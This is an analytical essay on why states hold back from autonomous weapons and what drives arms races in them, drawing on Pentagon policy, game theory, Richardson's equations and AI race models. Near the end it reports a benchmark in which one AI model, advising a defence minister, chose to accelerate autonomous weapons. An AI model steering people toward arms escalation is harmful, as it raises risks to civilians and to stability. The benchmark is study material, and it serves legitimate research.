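# Why states hold back from some autonomous weapons, and what drives an arms race in them

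## What autonomous weapons are, and how to tell unwillingness from inability

An autonomous weapon, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote American policy on these weapons, says about 40 armed forces have had them since the early 1980s. His example is a gun that shoots down missiles heading for a ship. But armed forces have mostly not sent out weapons that search a wide area for vehicles or people and attack whatever fits a target description.

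Restraint here means not developing, fielding or using a weapon that one would expect a state to want. Governments might hold back from wide-area weapons because they don't want them, because they can't yet make or use them well, or because they haven't needed them. An outside observer sees no weapon in any of these cases, but the reason affects what a government does later. A government that finds the weapon repugnant may still abstain when it gets cheap, while one that was only waiting for the software to work will probably buy it as soon as it does.

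### Who chooses the target

Most of the argument starts from the US Defense Department's definition. The department's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), counts a weapon system as autonomous if, once someone has switched it on, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". To engage a target is to attack it. *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, uses nearly the same words but reports that states still disagree about definitions after more than a decade of talks.

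The definition does not mention intelligence or learning. It covers a gun from the 1980s that runs on fixed rules, but not a highly sophisticated drone whose pilot picks every target.

A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may do almost everything else by itself, including finding and tracking candidates, ranking them, timing the shot and homing in. The definition therefore depends on what counts as a specific group, which the department spelled out only in 2023. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts, but a particular model of tank does not. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the original directive, calls this the most significant clarification in the new text. If an operator sees four tanks crossing a field and sends four missiles after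 them, the missiles are semi-autonomous. The same missiles would be autonomous weapons if the operator instead sent them into a valley to hit any tank of that type they came across.

Terminal guidance is semi-autonomous because a human has already chosen the target. For example, a pilot flying a drone by radio picks out a truck on the screen. Jamming, which is radio interference that cuts the link between drone and pilot or blocks satellite navigation, then breaks the connection for the last kilometre, and software on board steers the drone the rest of the way. Horowitz describes Ukrainian drones that work roughly like this, and says that some may carry a library of targets they are allowed to hit. If a drone that has lost its link can drop the truck and pick something else from the library, it is an autonomous weapon under the directive's definition, because it can select a target itself.

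An ordinary remotely flown drone is even further from being autonomous, since the pilot both chooses the target and steers to the point of impact. Loitering munitions, which wait over an area and then dive on a target, are autonomous if they circle until they find their own target. They are not autonomous if they circle until the right moment to strike a target that a person designated before launch, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Refreshed Autonomous Weapons Policy Will Be Critical* makes clear.

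Journalists and diplomats often prefer to describe autonomous weapons by the human's place in a "loop". With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only what a person has chosen. With a human on the loop, the weapon chooses and attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody steps in after activation. WJLTA's *The Debate About Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Has Reached a Fever Pitch* (2021), a post on a law journal's blog, uses this scheme and notes that some weapons straddle the categories, such as Israel's Harpy, which can loiter for up to two and a half hours. The scheme is handy, but the phrase "human in the loop" appears nowhere in Pentagon policy, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*.

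The two vocabularies line up like this:

| Human control | What the person does | Category under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Chooses each target or specific group | Semi-autonomous |
| On the loop | Watches and can stop an attack | Autonomous (operator-supervised) |
| Out of the loop | Activates the weapon, then nothing | Autonomous |

People who object to "fully autonomous weapons" usually mean those in the bottom row. The directive's definition also covers the middle row, so a ship's gun with a sailor standing at the override switch is an autonomous weapon. Horowitz rightly complains that nobody knows what "fully autonomous" means. Two governments can both promise never to build such weapons and mean different things.

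These weapons are also hard to count because many of them have several modes. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* describes a gun system for shooting down rockets and mortar shells that meets different Pentagon definitions depending on how its crew has set it. A photograph of the gun can't show which definition applies. In *Defining Autonomy*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande want the definition to cover command software as well as drones and missiles. A program that merges sensor feeds, picks targets and assigns a drone to each one is selecting and engaging targets in the directive's sense, even if the drones only go where the program sends them. If Bondar and Mande are right, a state could hand over the choice of target to software without owning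 any autonomous drones.

### The weapons that the question is about

Ship-defence guns have caused little public alarm because they fire at incoming missiles, close to the ship and for a short time, with a crew on board who can switch them off. The Pentagon's directive lets supervised weapons that defend ships, bases and vehicles against "materiel" targets skip the senior review that other autonomous weapons must pass. Scharre explains that materiel means equipment, not people.

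Radar-seeking missiles are just as familiar. A pilot believes that an enemy radar stands in a certain place and fires. The missile flies some distance, turns on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it, and nobody can call it back. Horowitz classes these as semi-autonomous, because the pilot had a target in mind. He also remarks that the radar might be on the roof of a school. (Mines attack without any further human decision as well, but the directive leaves them out of its scope.)

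The puzzle about restraint concerns weapons with some mix of three other features. The first is searching a wide area, which lengthens the time between a human's decision and the attack and lets more bystanders wander into view. The second is attacking people, since a fighter, someone surrendering and a farmer can look much alike to a camera. The third is learned image recognition. Horowitz describes how this would work. Engineers train an algorithm on many pictures of, say, Russian tanks and load it onto a loitering munition. The munition flies to an area, turns on its seeker and checks images until it finds a match, then attacks. Unlike older seekers, which follow rules written by an engineer, a learned classifier depends on its training pictures, and Scharre notes that such systems often have problems with transparency and explainability.

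All of these come in degrees. A munition that hunts warships on the open sea for ten minutes and one that hunts armed men in a town for a day are both autonomous weapons, but they have little else in common. In *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (Council on Foreign Relations, October 2026), Horowitz and Lauren Kahn conclude that lawmakers should ask how autonomous a weapon is instead of whether it is autonomous. This seems right for the study of restraint. States have not held back from autonomous weapons as a whole, so the better question is how far along each of these scales they have been willing to go.

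Restraint is not complete even for the most autonomous weapons. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, reports that ten drones struck a field near the Ukrainian city of Bakhmut about two years earlier and killed at least two soldiers, with AI identifying the targets. Bondar and Mande maintain that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, and that Russia's V2U has come closest. A few pages later, they write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems, which is hard to reconcile with that claim. Much of the conflict between the two accounts comes from differences in wording. Bondar and Mande use "end-to-end autonomy" to mean that a drone plans its own route, navigates without satellites, finds the target and decides how to strike it, which is much more than selecting and engaging a target. The Pentagon uses "fielding"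 to mean operational use, as opposed to tests and experiments. One attack by ten drones shows that someone was willing and able to do it once, but not that an army does it routinely.

### Preference, constraint and lack of need

There are three competing explanations for restraint. Preference means that a state would hold back even if the weapon were cheap, reliable and allowed, perhaps because its government thinks it wrong to let software choose whom to kill or fears for its reputation. Constraint means that limits of technology, data, industry, organisation, law or politics stop a state from having or using a weapon it wants. Lack of need means that existing weapons already do the job well enough.

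A simple rule shows how these fit together. A state builds a weapon if the weapon is feasible and

value − cost − normative cost > 0

Value stands for operational need, or how much the weapon would help with a task that existing weapons do badly. It depends partly on doctrine, an armed force's settled ideas about how it will fight. Tank-hunting drones are worth more to an army that plans to stop an armoured invasion than to one that plans to patrol a border. Cost includes money, data, testing, training and the harm that failures would do to the state's own forces. Normative cost is what the government feels it loses, morally or in reputation, by building or using the weapon. Feasibility is a yes or no, because some weapons are not for sale this year at any price and the law rules out others.

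Suppose a weapon is feasible for two states. State A puts its value at 6, its cost at 4 and its normative cost at 7. State B also puts the value at 6, but its weaker industry raises the cost to 8, and it has no scruples, so its normative cost is 0. The units are arbitrary, and nobody could measure these things so exactly. Now suppose the cost falls to 1 for both states, and then the value rises to 9.

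| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6 − 4 − 7 = −5, holds back | 6 − 8 − 0 = −2, holds back |
| Cost falls to 1 | 6 − 1 − 7 = −2, holds back | 6 − 1 − 0 = 5, builds |
| Value then rises to 9 | 9 − 1 − 7 = 1, builds | 9 − 1 − 0 = 8, still builds |

An observer at the start sees two states without the weapon, and can infer only that its value to each state did not exceed the two costs combined, or that the weapon wasn't feasible. Many combinations of value and cost fit that, so the observer can't even tell that A is further from building the weapon than B. A weapon's absence, however long it lasts, therefore can't show which explanation is correct.

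State A's restraint was a real preference, since even a free weapon would have left it at 6 − 0 − 7 = −1. But a high enough value outweighs that preference, and with the cost at 1, A builds only if the value exceeds 8. Someone who looked only after the last step would see two armed states and might decide that A's moral objections had never been sincere, which would also be a mistake.

State B shows a weakness in the three-way division. It would also have built if the cost had stayed at 8 and the value had risen to 9, because 9 − 8 is also above zero. At the start, B could be described as either constrained or lacking the need, since its decision depends only on the gap between value and cost. An analyst can separate the two only by seeing whether the cost or the value changed, or by comparing B with states that had different costs or needs.

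Other reasons for restraint can also be mistaken for normative cost. Horowitz warns that people confuse moral objections to autonomous weapons with doubts about whether the weapons would work. An official who calls it unacceptable for a machine to pick targets may mean that it would be unacceptable even if the machine never erred, which is a preference. Or the official may mean that today's machines err too often, which is a complaint about reliability that better engineering could resolve. The test is whether the official would still object to a weapon that worked, and few official statements make this clear.

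### Whose preference?

The rule treats a state as a single decision-maker. In practice an army, a legislature, a president and a supplier each have some say, and one actor's preference can limit what another is able to do.

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill with rules for autonomous weapons. The weapons would have to allow for supervision by human operators and include ways to step in or end an attack, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). For senators who think that humans should keep control of force, such a clause expresses a preference. For an officer who would like a weapon without an off switch, it would be a constraint, about as solid as a missing component. (The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so the committee was hardly trying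 to keep the army away from them.)

Suppliers can also impose limits. Early in 2026 the AI company Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association calls unprecedented coercive actions. The refusal limited what the military could get from Anthropic, but it is less clear whether the company was unwilling to support such weapons or thought its models unable to run them. According to Horowitz, Anthropic said that autonomous weapons make sense and objected only that its kind of model wasn't ready for them. He also doubts that the Pentagon had asked for any such weapon. A government can also remove such limits by order. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), a presidential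 memorandum in June told agencies to make sure that no company can disable, degrade or modify AI that American forces depend on without prior approval.

Using the earlier numbers, suppose an army puts the value of a weapon at 6, the cost at 4 and the normative cost at 0. It would build the weapon, because the value exceeds the total cost by 2. If the legislature puts the normative cost at 7 and forbids the weapon, building it is no longer feasible for the army, and the country as a whole behaves exactly like state A. The country is then holding back by the legislature's choice but not the army's. This matters for prediction because an election could quickly end the restraint without any change in the technology or in what the generals want.

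### Three tests

A weapon's absence alone is weak evidence of why a state is holding back, so we have to look at how the state responds when any term in the rule changes. That response narrows down the possible reasons.

If a state starts building a weapon once a constraint lifts, such as when a component gets cheap, a law lapses or the software starts to work, then that constraint was holding it back; otherwise, something else was. State A declined to build at a value of 6 and a cost of 1, so its normative cost was at least 5, if the value really was 6. That assumption matters a lot, because a state with no scruples would also have declined if it had no use for the weapon.

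So it helps to watch what a state does when its need rises, for example because a war starts to go badly. A built when the value reached 9, which means that its normative cost was below 8. Together, the two observations place that cost between 5 and 8. (It was 7.) A state that still abstained at a value of 20, when a cheap, working weapon was available, would have shown a preference that very little could overcome. But if a desperate state abstains from a weapon it could not have obtained, we learn nothing about its scruples.

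In practice, need and constraints tend to change together. A war raises the need for a weapon, but it also makes more money available, produces data and makes lawyers more flexible. The Pentagon's directive even allows a waiver of the senior review in cases of urgent military need. So when a state at war adopts a weapon it had avoided, its need may have grown or its constraints may have shrunk, and usually both have happened.

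The remaining test is how a state responds when a rival builds the weapon. In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make a rival less safe and prompt it to respond. In an arms race, rivals rapidly build up weapons in response to each other. The rule has no term for rivals, so B's actions can affect A's decision only by changing one of the existing terms. In the earlier example, once the cost had fallen to 1, B had built the weapon and A stood at −2. B's new weapon might raise the weapon's value to A from 6 to 9, since A now has something to match. Or it might lower A's normative cost from 7 to 4, since breaking a taboo is less shameful when another state has already broken it. Either way, A ends up at 1 and builds. This reaction shows that A's restraint depended on B's, but it doesn't show whether A built out of fear or because B had weakened the taboo. If A had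 not reacted, it might have been firmly opposed, unable to build, or simply not worried about B.

Observers can also easily mistake independent decisions to build for reactions to a rival. Imagine two states like B, with no scruples and a cost of 8, and let the cost fall to 1 for both in the same year. Both build at once, and each would have done so even if the other had not existed. Newspapers will still call it an arms race, and each government may well point to the other to justify its budget. Showing that a race is going on requires evidence that at least one side would have built less, or later, if its rival had been held back.

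## What formal models say about when rivals build and when they hold back

A government deciding whether to build a weapon has to guess what its rival will do, and the rival is making the same guess about it. Theorists use formal models to work out what the two sides will do. They developed the classic models for battleships and nuclear missiles, and many recent ones are about superintelligent AI. Hardly any are about autonomous weapons, so most of the relevant theory comes from work on other technologies.

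### The security dilemma

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis starts from the fact that no authority stands above states to enforce their agreements, so a state that feels unsafe has to protect itself. The security dilemma is that the steps it takes can make other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours, but the navy that Britain needed before the First World War to protect its shipping lanes could also raid any coast and cut off any country's trade. When Germany built a fleet, the British foreign secretary complained that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls this half correct. Germany did mean to use its fleet against Britain, but the British overlooked how vulnerable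 German colonies and trade already were to the British navy.

Governments make the dilemma worse when they don't realise that they look threatening. In 1949 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, told senators that the NATO treaty threatened only aggressors, and that any nation objecting to it should remember that the guilty flee when nobody pursues them. On that reasoning, every Soviet protest was evidence of guilt. Governments can also make the opposite mistake, as British leaders did in the 1930s when they took Hitler for a man with limited grievances and tried to conciliate him.

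How bad the dilemma gets depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether weapons for defence look different from weapons for attack. Jervis combines these into four possible worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Defensive weapons look like offensive ones** | Doubly dangerous, with arms races likely | A dilemma remains, but both sides can be fairly safe |
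| **Defensive weapons look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible | Doubly stable |

Some autonomous weapons threaten rivals more than others. A gun that can only shoot down missiles near its own ship doesn't threaten a rival much. But a loitering munition that hunts tanks can stop an invasion or clear the way for one, and the rival can't tell from looking at it which its owner intends.

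### Two games

Jervis used two simple games to see when states would cooperate. In both, each of two rivals builds a weapon or holds back without knowing what the other will choose. The numbers show how much a state likes each outcome.

| Outcome for a state | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 | 4 |
| It builds alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both build | 2 | 2 |
| It restrains alone | 1 | 1 |

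In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by building whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, the state gets 4 by building and 3 by holding back. If the rival builds, it gets 2 by building and 1 by holding back. So both build and get 2 each, although both would have got 3 by holding back. Trust doesn't help, because even a state that knew its rival would hold back would gain by building.

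The assurance game, which Jervis calls the Stag Hunt after a story of Rousseau's, has one difference. A state would rather that neither side had the weapon than be the only one to have it. Suppose it thinks that its rival will restrain with probability p. Its expected payoffs are:

restrain: 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p

build: 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

Restraint is at least as good as building when 1 + 3p ≥ 2 + p, or p ≥ 0.5, where p is the probability that the other state holds back. So two states that would both prefer a world without the weapon will still build it if each thinks the other is more likely to build than to hold back.

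The 50 per cent figure comes from treating the payoffs as amounts, whereas Jervis used them only as rankings. It depends especially on how bad it is to be caught without the weapon. Jervis thought fear of this drove the security dilemma more than anything else. If restraining alone yielded −5 instead of 1, a state would need to be 87.5 per cent sure of its rival's restraint before holding back became the better choice. After the Napoleonic Wars, Austria, surrounded by strong powers, wanted to police its neighbours' politics, while Britain, on its island, could wait and see. Similarly, a state that could copy a rival's autonomous drones within months can hold back with less certainty about its rival than a state that might lose a war to them in the first week.

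In the prisoner's dilemma, moral objections can make restraint the better choice whatever the rival does, which trust can't do. Suppose a state's objections lower each of its "build" payoffs by 2. Building alone then yields 2, less than the 3 from mutual restraint, and building when the rival builds yields 0, less than the 1 from restraining alone. Any reduction above 1 would be enough, since building never gained a state more than 1. If only one of the two states has these objections, it restrains and gets 1, while its rival builds and gets 4.

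Scruples may also depend on what others do. Suppose that violating the norm lowers a state's payoff by 2 if it builds alone but by only 0.5 if its rival builds too. When the rival holds back, building still yields 2 and restraint 3, but when the rival builds, building yields 1.5 and restraint only 1. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which restraint is the better choice if the rival is more than one-third likely to restrain itself. A taboo that seems solid could therefore collapse soon after the first violation, even if no one's values have changed.

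If both sides building is the worst outcome for each, the game becomes Chicken. That might be true of two fleets of autonomous weapons that could start a war by accident. Each state then wants to build only if it expects its rival to hold back, so each tries to look as though it has already committed to building.

### Build-ups over time

The games so far involve a single choice, but real build-ups go on for years. Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served with an ambulance unit in the First World War, described them with a pair of equations. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, writes them as

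dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two countries' levels of arms, and dx/dt and dy/dt are how fast those levels change. The numbers k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms. The fatigue terms, a and b, measure how much a country's existing arms discourage it from adding more. The grievance terms, g and h, represent what pushes a country to arm even if its rival has no arms.

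Arms settle at a steady level if ab is greater than kl, so that fatigue outweighs reaction. Take two identical countries with a = 1 and g = 1. Their arms are always equal, and the equations reduce to dx/dt = (k − 1)x + 1. If k is below 1, growth stops at x = 1/(1 − k). That gives 2 when k = 0.5 and 10 when k = 0.9. When k = 1.1, arms grow without limit. Starting from nothing, and counting time in years, the build-ups look like this:

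| Reaction (k) | After 2 years | After 10 years | After 30 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 6.3 | 9.5 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 2.2 | 17.2 | 191 | No limit |

After two years, an observer could hardly tell the build-up that will level off at 10 from the one that will never stop. The model fits what Jervis says about defence. If defending is cheaper than attacking, a state can answer a rival's build-up with a smaller one, the rival's next response is smaller still, and both build-ups level off.

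A runaway arms race can happen without hostility. Suppose k = 1.1 and g = −1, where the negative g means that both countries are content with each other. Their arms shrink if they start below 10 but grow without limit if they start above 10. The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* quote Richardson's view that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions is "really only defensiveness".

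Richardson tested his equations on the combined defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. He plotted the yearly increase against the total, and the points fell almost exactly on a straight line. Its slope implied that reaction exceeded fatigue by about 0.73 a year, which meant a runaway race. But he had only four points, and he assumed for simplicity that the two alliances had identical coefficients.

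The same growth could also have come from inside each country, for example from an arms industry with political connections, or from both sides responding to a third country. Smith calls this an identification problem, because different models predict the same data. Later researchers estimated the equations for many pairs of rivals, and most surveys of their work find little evidence of stable relationships of this kind. India and Pakistan seemed to fit the equations from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down around the time both became nuclear powers.

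Richardson also modeled each country as reacting to the gap between the two arsenals instead of to the size of its rival's. In that version, arms levels always stabilize. He rejected it because arms races do happen. The prediction of a runaway race therefore depends on an assumption about what governments react to.

Smith recounts an argument by the economists Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator that Richardson's approach fails for weapons with increasing returns, where each extra unit of effort produces more than the last. Two rivals could then settle at either a high or a low level of arms, and an agreement might move them from one to the other. Autonomous weapons could well have increasing returns, because targeting software costs a lot to write and almost nothing to copy.

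### Racing to the precipice

AI rivals are rarely as evenly matched as the two countries in that example. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams of unequal ability that compete to build the first transformative AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) sets out that model's equations, then adds a scheme for sharing profits.

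Each team has a capability, which is how fast it could go with no precautions. It chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, the chance that its AI won't cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. Winning without a disaster is worth 1, and a disaster leaves every team with 0. Enmity, also between 0 and 1, measures how bad a team finds a rival's victory compared with a disaster. At an enmity of 0.4, a team finds losing 40 per cent as bad as a disaster, and at 1 it finds them equally bad.

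Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is 0.2 ahead of the runner-up, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety of 0.6, the runner-up can win by choosing just under 0.4. Winning would be worth almost 0.4 to it and losing only 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so it cuts its safety and overtakes. If the leader chooses 0.4 instead, the runner-up would have to choose less than 0.2 to win. Winning would then be worth less than 0.2 and losing 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so it lets the leader win. So 0.4 is the highest safety the leader can choose and still win. In general, the winner's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

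More teams and more enmity both raise the risk of disaster. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 and enmity is at its maximum, the average risk is 83 per cent with two teams and 92 per cent with five. Halving the enmity lowers the risk with two teams to 67 per cent.

Teams that know more about their position can face a higher overall risk, as Bova and colleagues note. The model has one version in which each team knows only its own capability, and another in which no team knows even that. In the two-team example with maximum enmity, the risk is 83 per cent when both capabilities are known and 75 per cent when neither is. A team that knows it is narrowly behind also knows that a small cut in safety would win the race, and the leader has to allow for that. This doesn't mean that secrecy is generally good. In the assurance game, restraint becomes possible when a state knows its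 rival's intention to hold back, rather than its capability.

The model fits autonomous weapons only loosely. Coming first is worth less, because a rival can field a similar drone a year later and the race goes on. That should make builders more careful than in the model. But they may also have less reason to be careful, because a targeting failure mostly hurts bystanders and nearby troops, not everyone, and a government may care less about foreign civilians than about a catastrophe that would harm it too.

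### A simulated race in autonomous weapons

One study deals directly with autonomous weapons. It began as *Modelling a Race for Autonomy* (2023), the master's thesis Wilmes wrote at Delft University of Technology with the Dutch research institute TNO. Wilmes and van Waas (2024) then presented the results to a NATO audience in *Understanding Arms Races for Autonomous Military Capabilities*. They used system dynamics, a method for simulating quantities that build up and run down over time, with feedback and delays. They started from a 1984 simulation of Richardson's equations.

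The model has two fictitious states. The leader has the bigger economy, better technology and faster procurement, while the riser has the faster-growing economy. Each state estimates the other's autonomous systems, with an error of up to about 25 per cent, decides how big a margin of superiority it wants, and orders more. Its budget, supply of scientists and access to parts such as chips and sensors limit what it gets. The leader also has stricter ethical standards, which the model represents as more operators for each system and longer training.

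Wilmes and van Waas ran the model 5,000 times with different settings, simulating 30 years each time. They counted an arms race whenever a state's defence spending rose by more than half within five years. This happened in about 40 per cent of runs (although their abstract says "most"), and in about four-fifths of those races both states' spending surged. Races were more common when the states reacted quickly to each other. The winner was the state with the more effective fleet at the end, measured as the number of systems times their average effectiveness.

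| Strategy | Runs with an arms race | Races the leader wins | Runs without a race in which the leader ends ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 26% | 50% |
| Both cap autonomy | 29% | 12% | 49% |
| Leader obstructs the riser | 10% | 87% | 85% |
| Each obstructs the other | 0% | – | 97% |

The cap required a human to approve each action before the system carried it out. Under the cap, races were less common, but the leader lost more of them because states that couldn't compete on quality competed on numbers. Obstruction meant cutting off the rival's funds, scientists and components.

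In the runs that the riser won, the leader needed more people to operate its systems than the riser did. Needing more operators per drone means a state can field fewer drones on the same budget. Suppose a drone costs 1 and a trained operator costs 0.5. A state that needs two operators per drone pays 2 for each working drone and gets 50 drones from a budget of 100. A state that needs one operator for every two drones pays 1.25 and gets 80. Wilmes and van Waas conclude that a leader whose standards badly hamper it might consider relaxing them, after weighing the consequences for its reputation.

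The model is too weak a basis for that advice. Human control hurts the leader in the model largely because it means extra staff and training. In reality, one person can approve the targets of many drones, and even an army with no scruples needs people to launch and repair them. Human control might also prevent attacks on the wrong targets, which would be a military advantage as well as a moral one.

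The figures also make obstruction look better than it is, because the model leaves out its costs and the chance that it fails. The model also leaves out war, diplomacy, trade, other countries, and whether the weapons suit attack or defence. The percentages are shares of the settings tested, so a 40 per cent share for races doesn't mean that two real rivals have a 40 per cent chance of a race.

### When a lead helps and when it hurts

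A long lead gives a state time to be careful. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader can take full safety precautions once its lead is at least as large as the enmity. Jervis similarly argues that a state which can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does. Opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb thought America's margin of safety was large enough to survive a Soviet lead. Supporters thought catastrophe was almost certain if the Soviets got the bomb first. The two sides disagreed about how much harm coming second would do, which mattered at least as much as who was ahead.

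*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states deciding whether to race towards superintelligence. In the model, the frontrunner may pause from a position of strength, while the laggard is tempted to cut corners. With autonomous weapons, one obvious way to do that is to skip testing in bad weather, under jamming, against decoys and near civilians. The temptation is strongest when the gap is small. A laggard that is far behind wouldn't catch up by skipping these tests, so it has little reason to skip them.

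A shrinking lead pressures the leader too. In the precipice model, with enmity at 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 1 when its lead is 0.5 but only 0.2 when its lead is 0.1. In the Dutch simulation, races intensify when the riser catches up in quality, because the leader responds by buying heavily.

The leader may even want to fight while it is still ahead. Suppose it has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war now but only a 40 per cent chance in five years. Victory is worth 10, any war does damage worth 2, and lasting peace is worth 6. Fighting now yields 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5. Waiting yields 6 if peace lasts, and 0.4 × 10 − 2 = 2 if war comes anyway. If the chance of a later war is w, the leader values waiting at 6 − 4w. It therefore prefers to fight now if it thinks w is above 25 per cent. If its chance of winning stayed at 70 per cent, a later war would also be worth 5, so waiting would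 never be worth less than fighting now. Bismarck once called preventive war suicide from fear of death, but he also thought that a government that believed war was inevitable would not let the enemy choose when to start it.

In this example the leader knows its odds. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two states could both expect to win a war, or both fear that the other is about to overtake them. The paper is about superintelligence, but the difficulty applies just as much to targeting software, because a rival can hardly see the software's quality from outside.

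Theorists disagree about whether the risk of disaster would slow such a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a situation in which players deploy early no matter how large the catastrophe might be. This makes some sense if each player expects its rival to deploy anyway, because it faces the risk whether or not it holds back.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion, using a model of two firms that can each change their speed of development at any time. At intermediate levels of risk, neither firm gains by changing course alone, whether both are racing at full speed or both have slowed down to let safety work catch up. Faster progress on safety, greater danger and more patient firms all favour slowing down. But the firms may end up racing even when safety work can advance nearly as fast as the technology.

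### Showing and checking restraint

In an assurance game, each state needs to convince the other that it will hold back, but a promise alone is easy to make. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it wouldn't use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Their answers draw on older work about how states make promises that others believe.

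One method is tying hands, which means creating a penalty for breaking a promise later. For example, a president might make a public pledge that the government would be embarrassed to break. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a penalty for building works like a normative cost, so any penalty above 1 makes restraint the better choice. But the gains from breaking the promise may grow. If the weapon turns out to be decisive and building alone yields 10 instead of 4, the penalty has to exceed 7. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They also describe a type shift problem, in which governments and their aims change, so a rival that trusts today's leaders may not trust the next ones.

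A stronger method is to make the promise difficult or impossible to break, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. For instance, a state could build a missile without a seeker, so that it couldn't search for targets even if someone later changed its software. The missile would be somewhat less useful to the state, which is partly why a rival might believe the promise.

Most autonomous weapons, though, are hard to check. Wilmes and van Waas contrast autonomy with nuclear weapons, which inspectors can count. A drone that waits for a person's approval may be physically identical to one that doesn't, and its owner could change the software after the inspectors leave. Much of the technology is also civilian, so a ban on the parts would be hard to enforce.

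Even imperfect inspection can persuade a state to hold back. Suppose a state in the assurance game thinks its rival is 40 per cent likely to restrain, which is below the 50 per cent it needs. Inspectors visit and find nothing. If inspectors catch a cheating rival half the time, the state should now put the chance of restraint at 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5), or 57 per cent, and hold back. If they catch one only a tenth of the time, the figure is about 43 per cent, and the state builds. In this example, inspectors need to catch a cheating rival at least a third of the time for a clean inspection to raise the figure to 50 per cent.

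In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, even perfect inspection would achieve nothing, because a state gains by building even when it knows its rival is holding back. Inspection helps only if the game repeats and cheating has consequences. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) explains that repeated play can sustain cooperation if the players are patient enough and can detect and punish cheating. Suppose each state holds back until it sees the other build, and then builds for ever. A state that cheats gains 1 in the first year (4 instead of 3) and loses 1 in every later year (2 instead of 3). It holds back if it values next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's. If its rival takes five years to notice, it gains 1 in each of those years, and holds back only if it values each year's payoff at least 87 per cent as much as the previous year's. A treaty on software that takes years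 to check therefore needs much more patient governments than a treaty on missile silos, which can be checked faster.

Jervis suggests splitting a large bargain into a series of small ones. Each side can then see whether the other has kept its word, and loses little if the other has cheated. Two states might begin by agreeing not to field one type of weapon for a year, and extend the agreement only if both comply.

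### Which game are states in?

Formal models can't tell us when rivals will build autonomous weapons and when they will hold back, because the modelers choose the payoffs. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma and defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. That formula leaves out the danger of an accident, so more capability always makes a state more secure, whatever its rival does. A large enough penalty for accidents could change that conclusion.

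*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of how AI models behave in strategic dilemmas, does something similar for autonomous weapons. A model has to advise a defence minister who is negotiating limits on them with a rival, and the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate and Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit. If the minister preferred neither side being armed to being the only one armed, the scenario would be an assurance game. The paper contains no evidence about which of these outcomes a real defence minister would prefer.

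We can't easily tell from states' behavior which game they are in. If two states both build, they might be in a prisoner's dilemma, or in an assurance game without enough trust. If both hold back, they might be in an assurance game, or in a prisoner's dilemma with strong scruples or many repetitions, or they might be unable to build the weapon. Dasdan uses the rapid growth of drone production in Russia and Ukraine to illustrate competitive pressure. But countries at war already know that the other side isn't holding back, and both games predict that they will then build.

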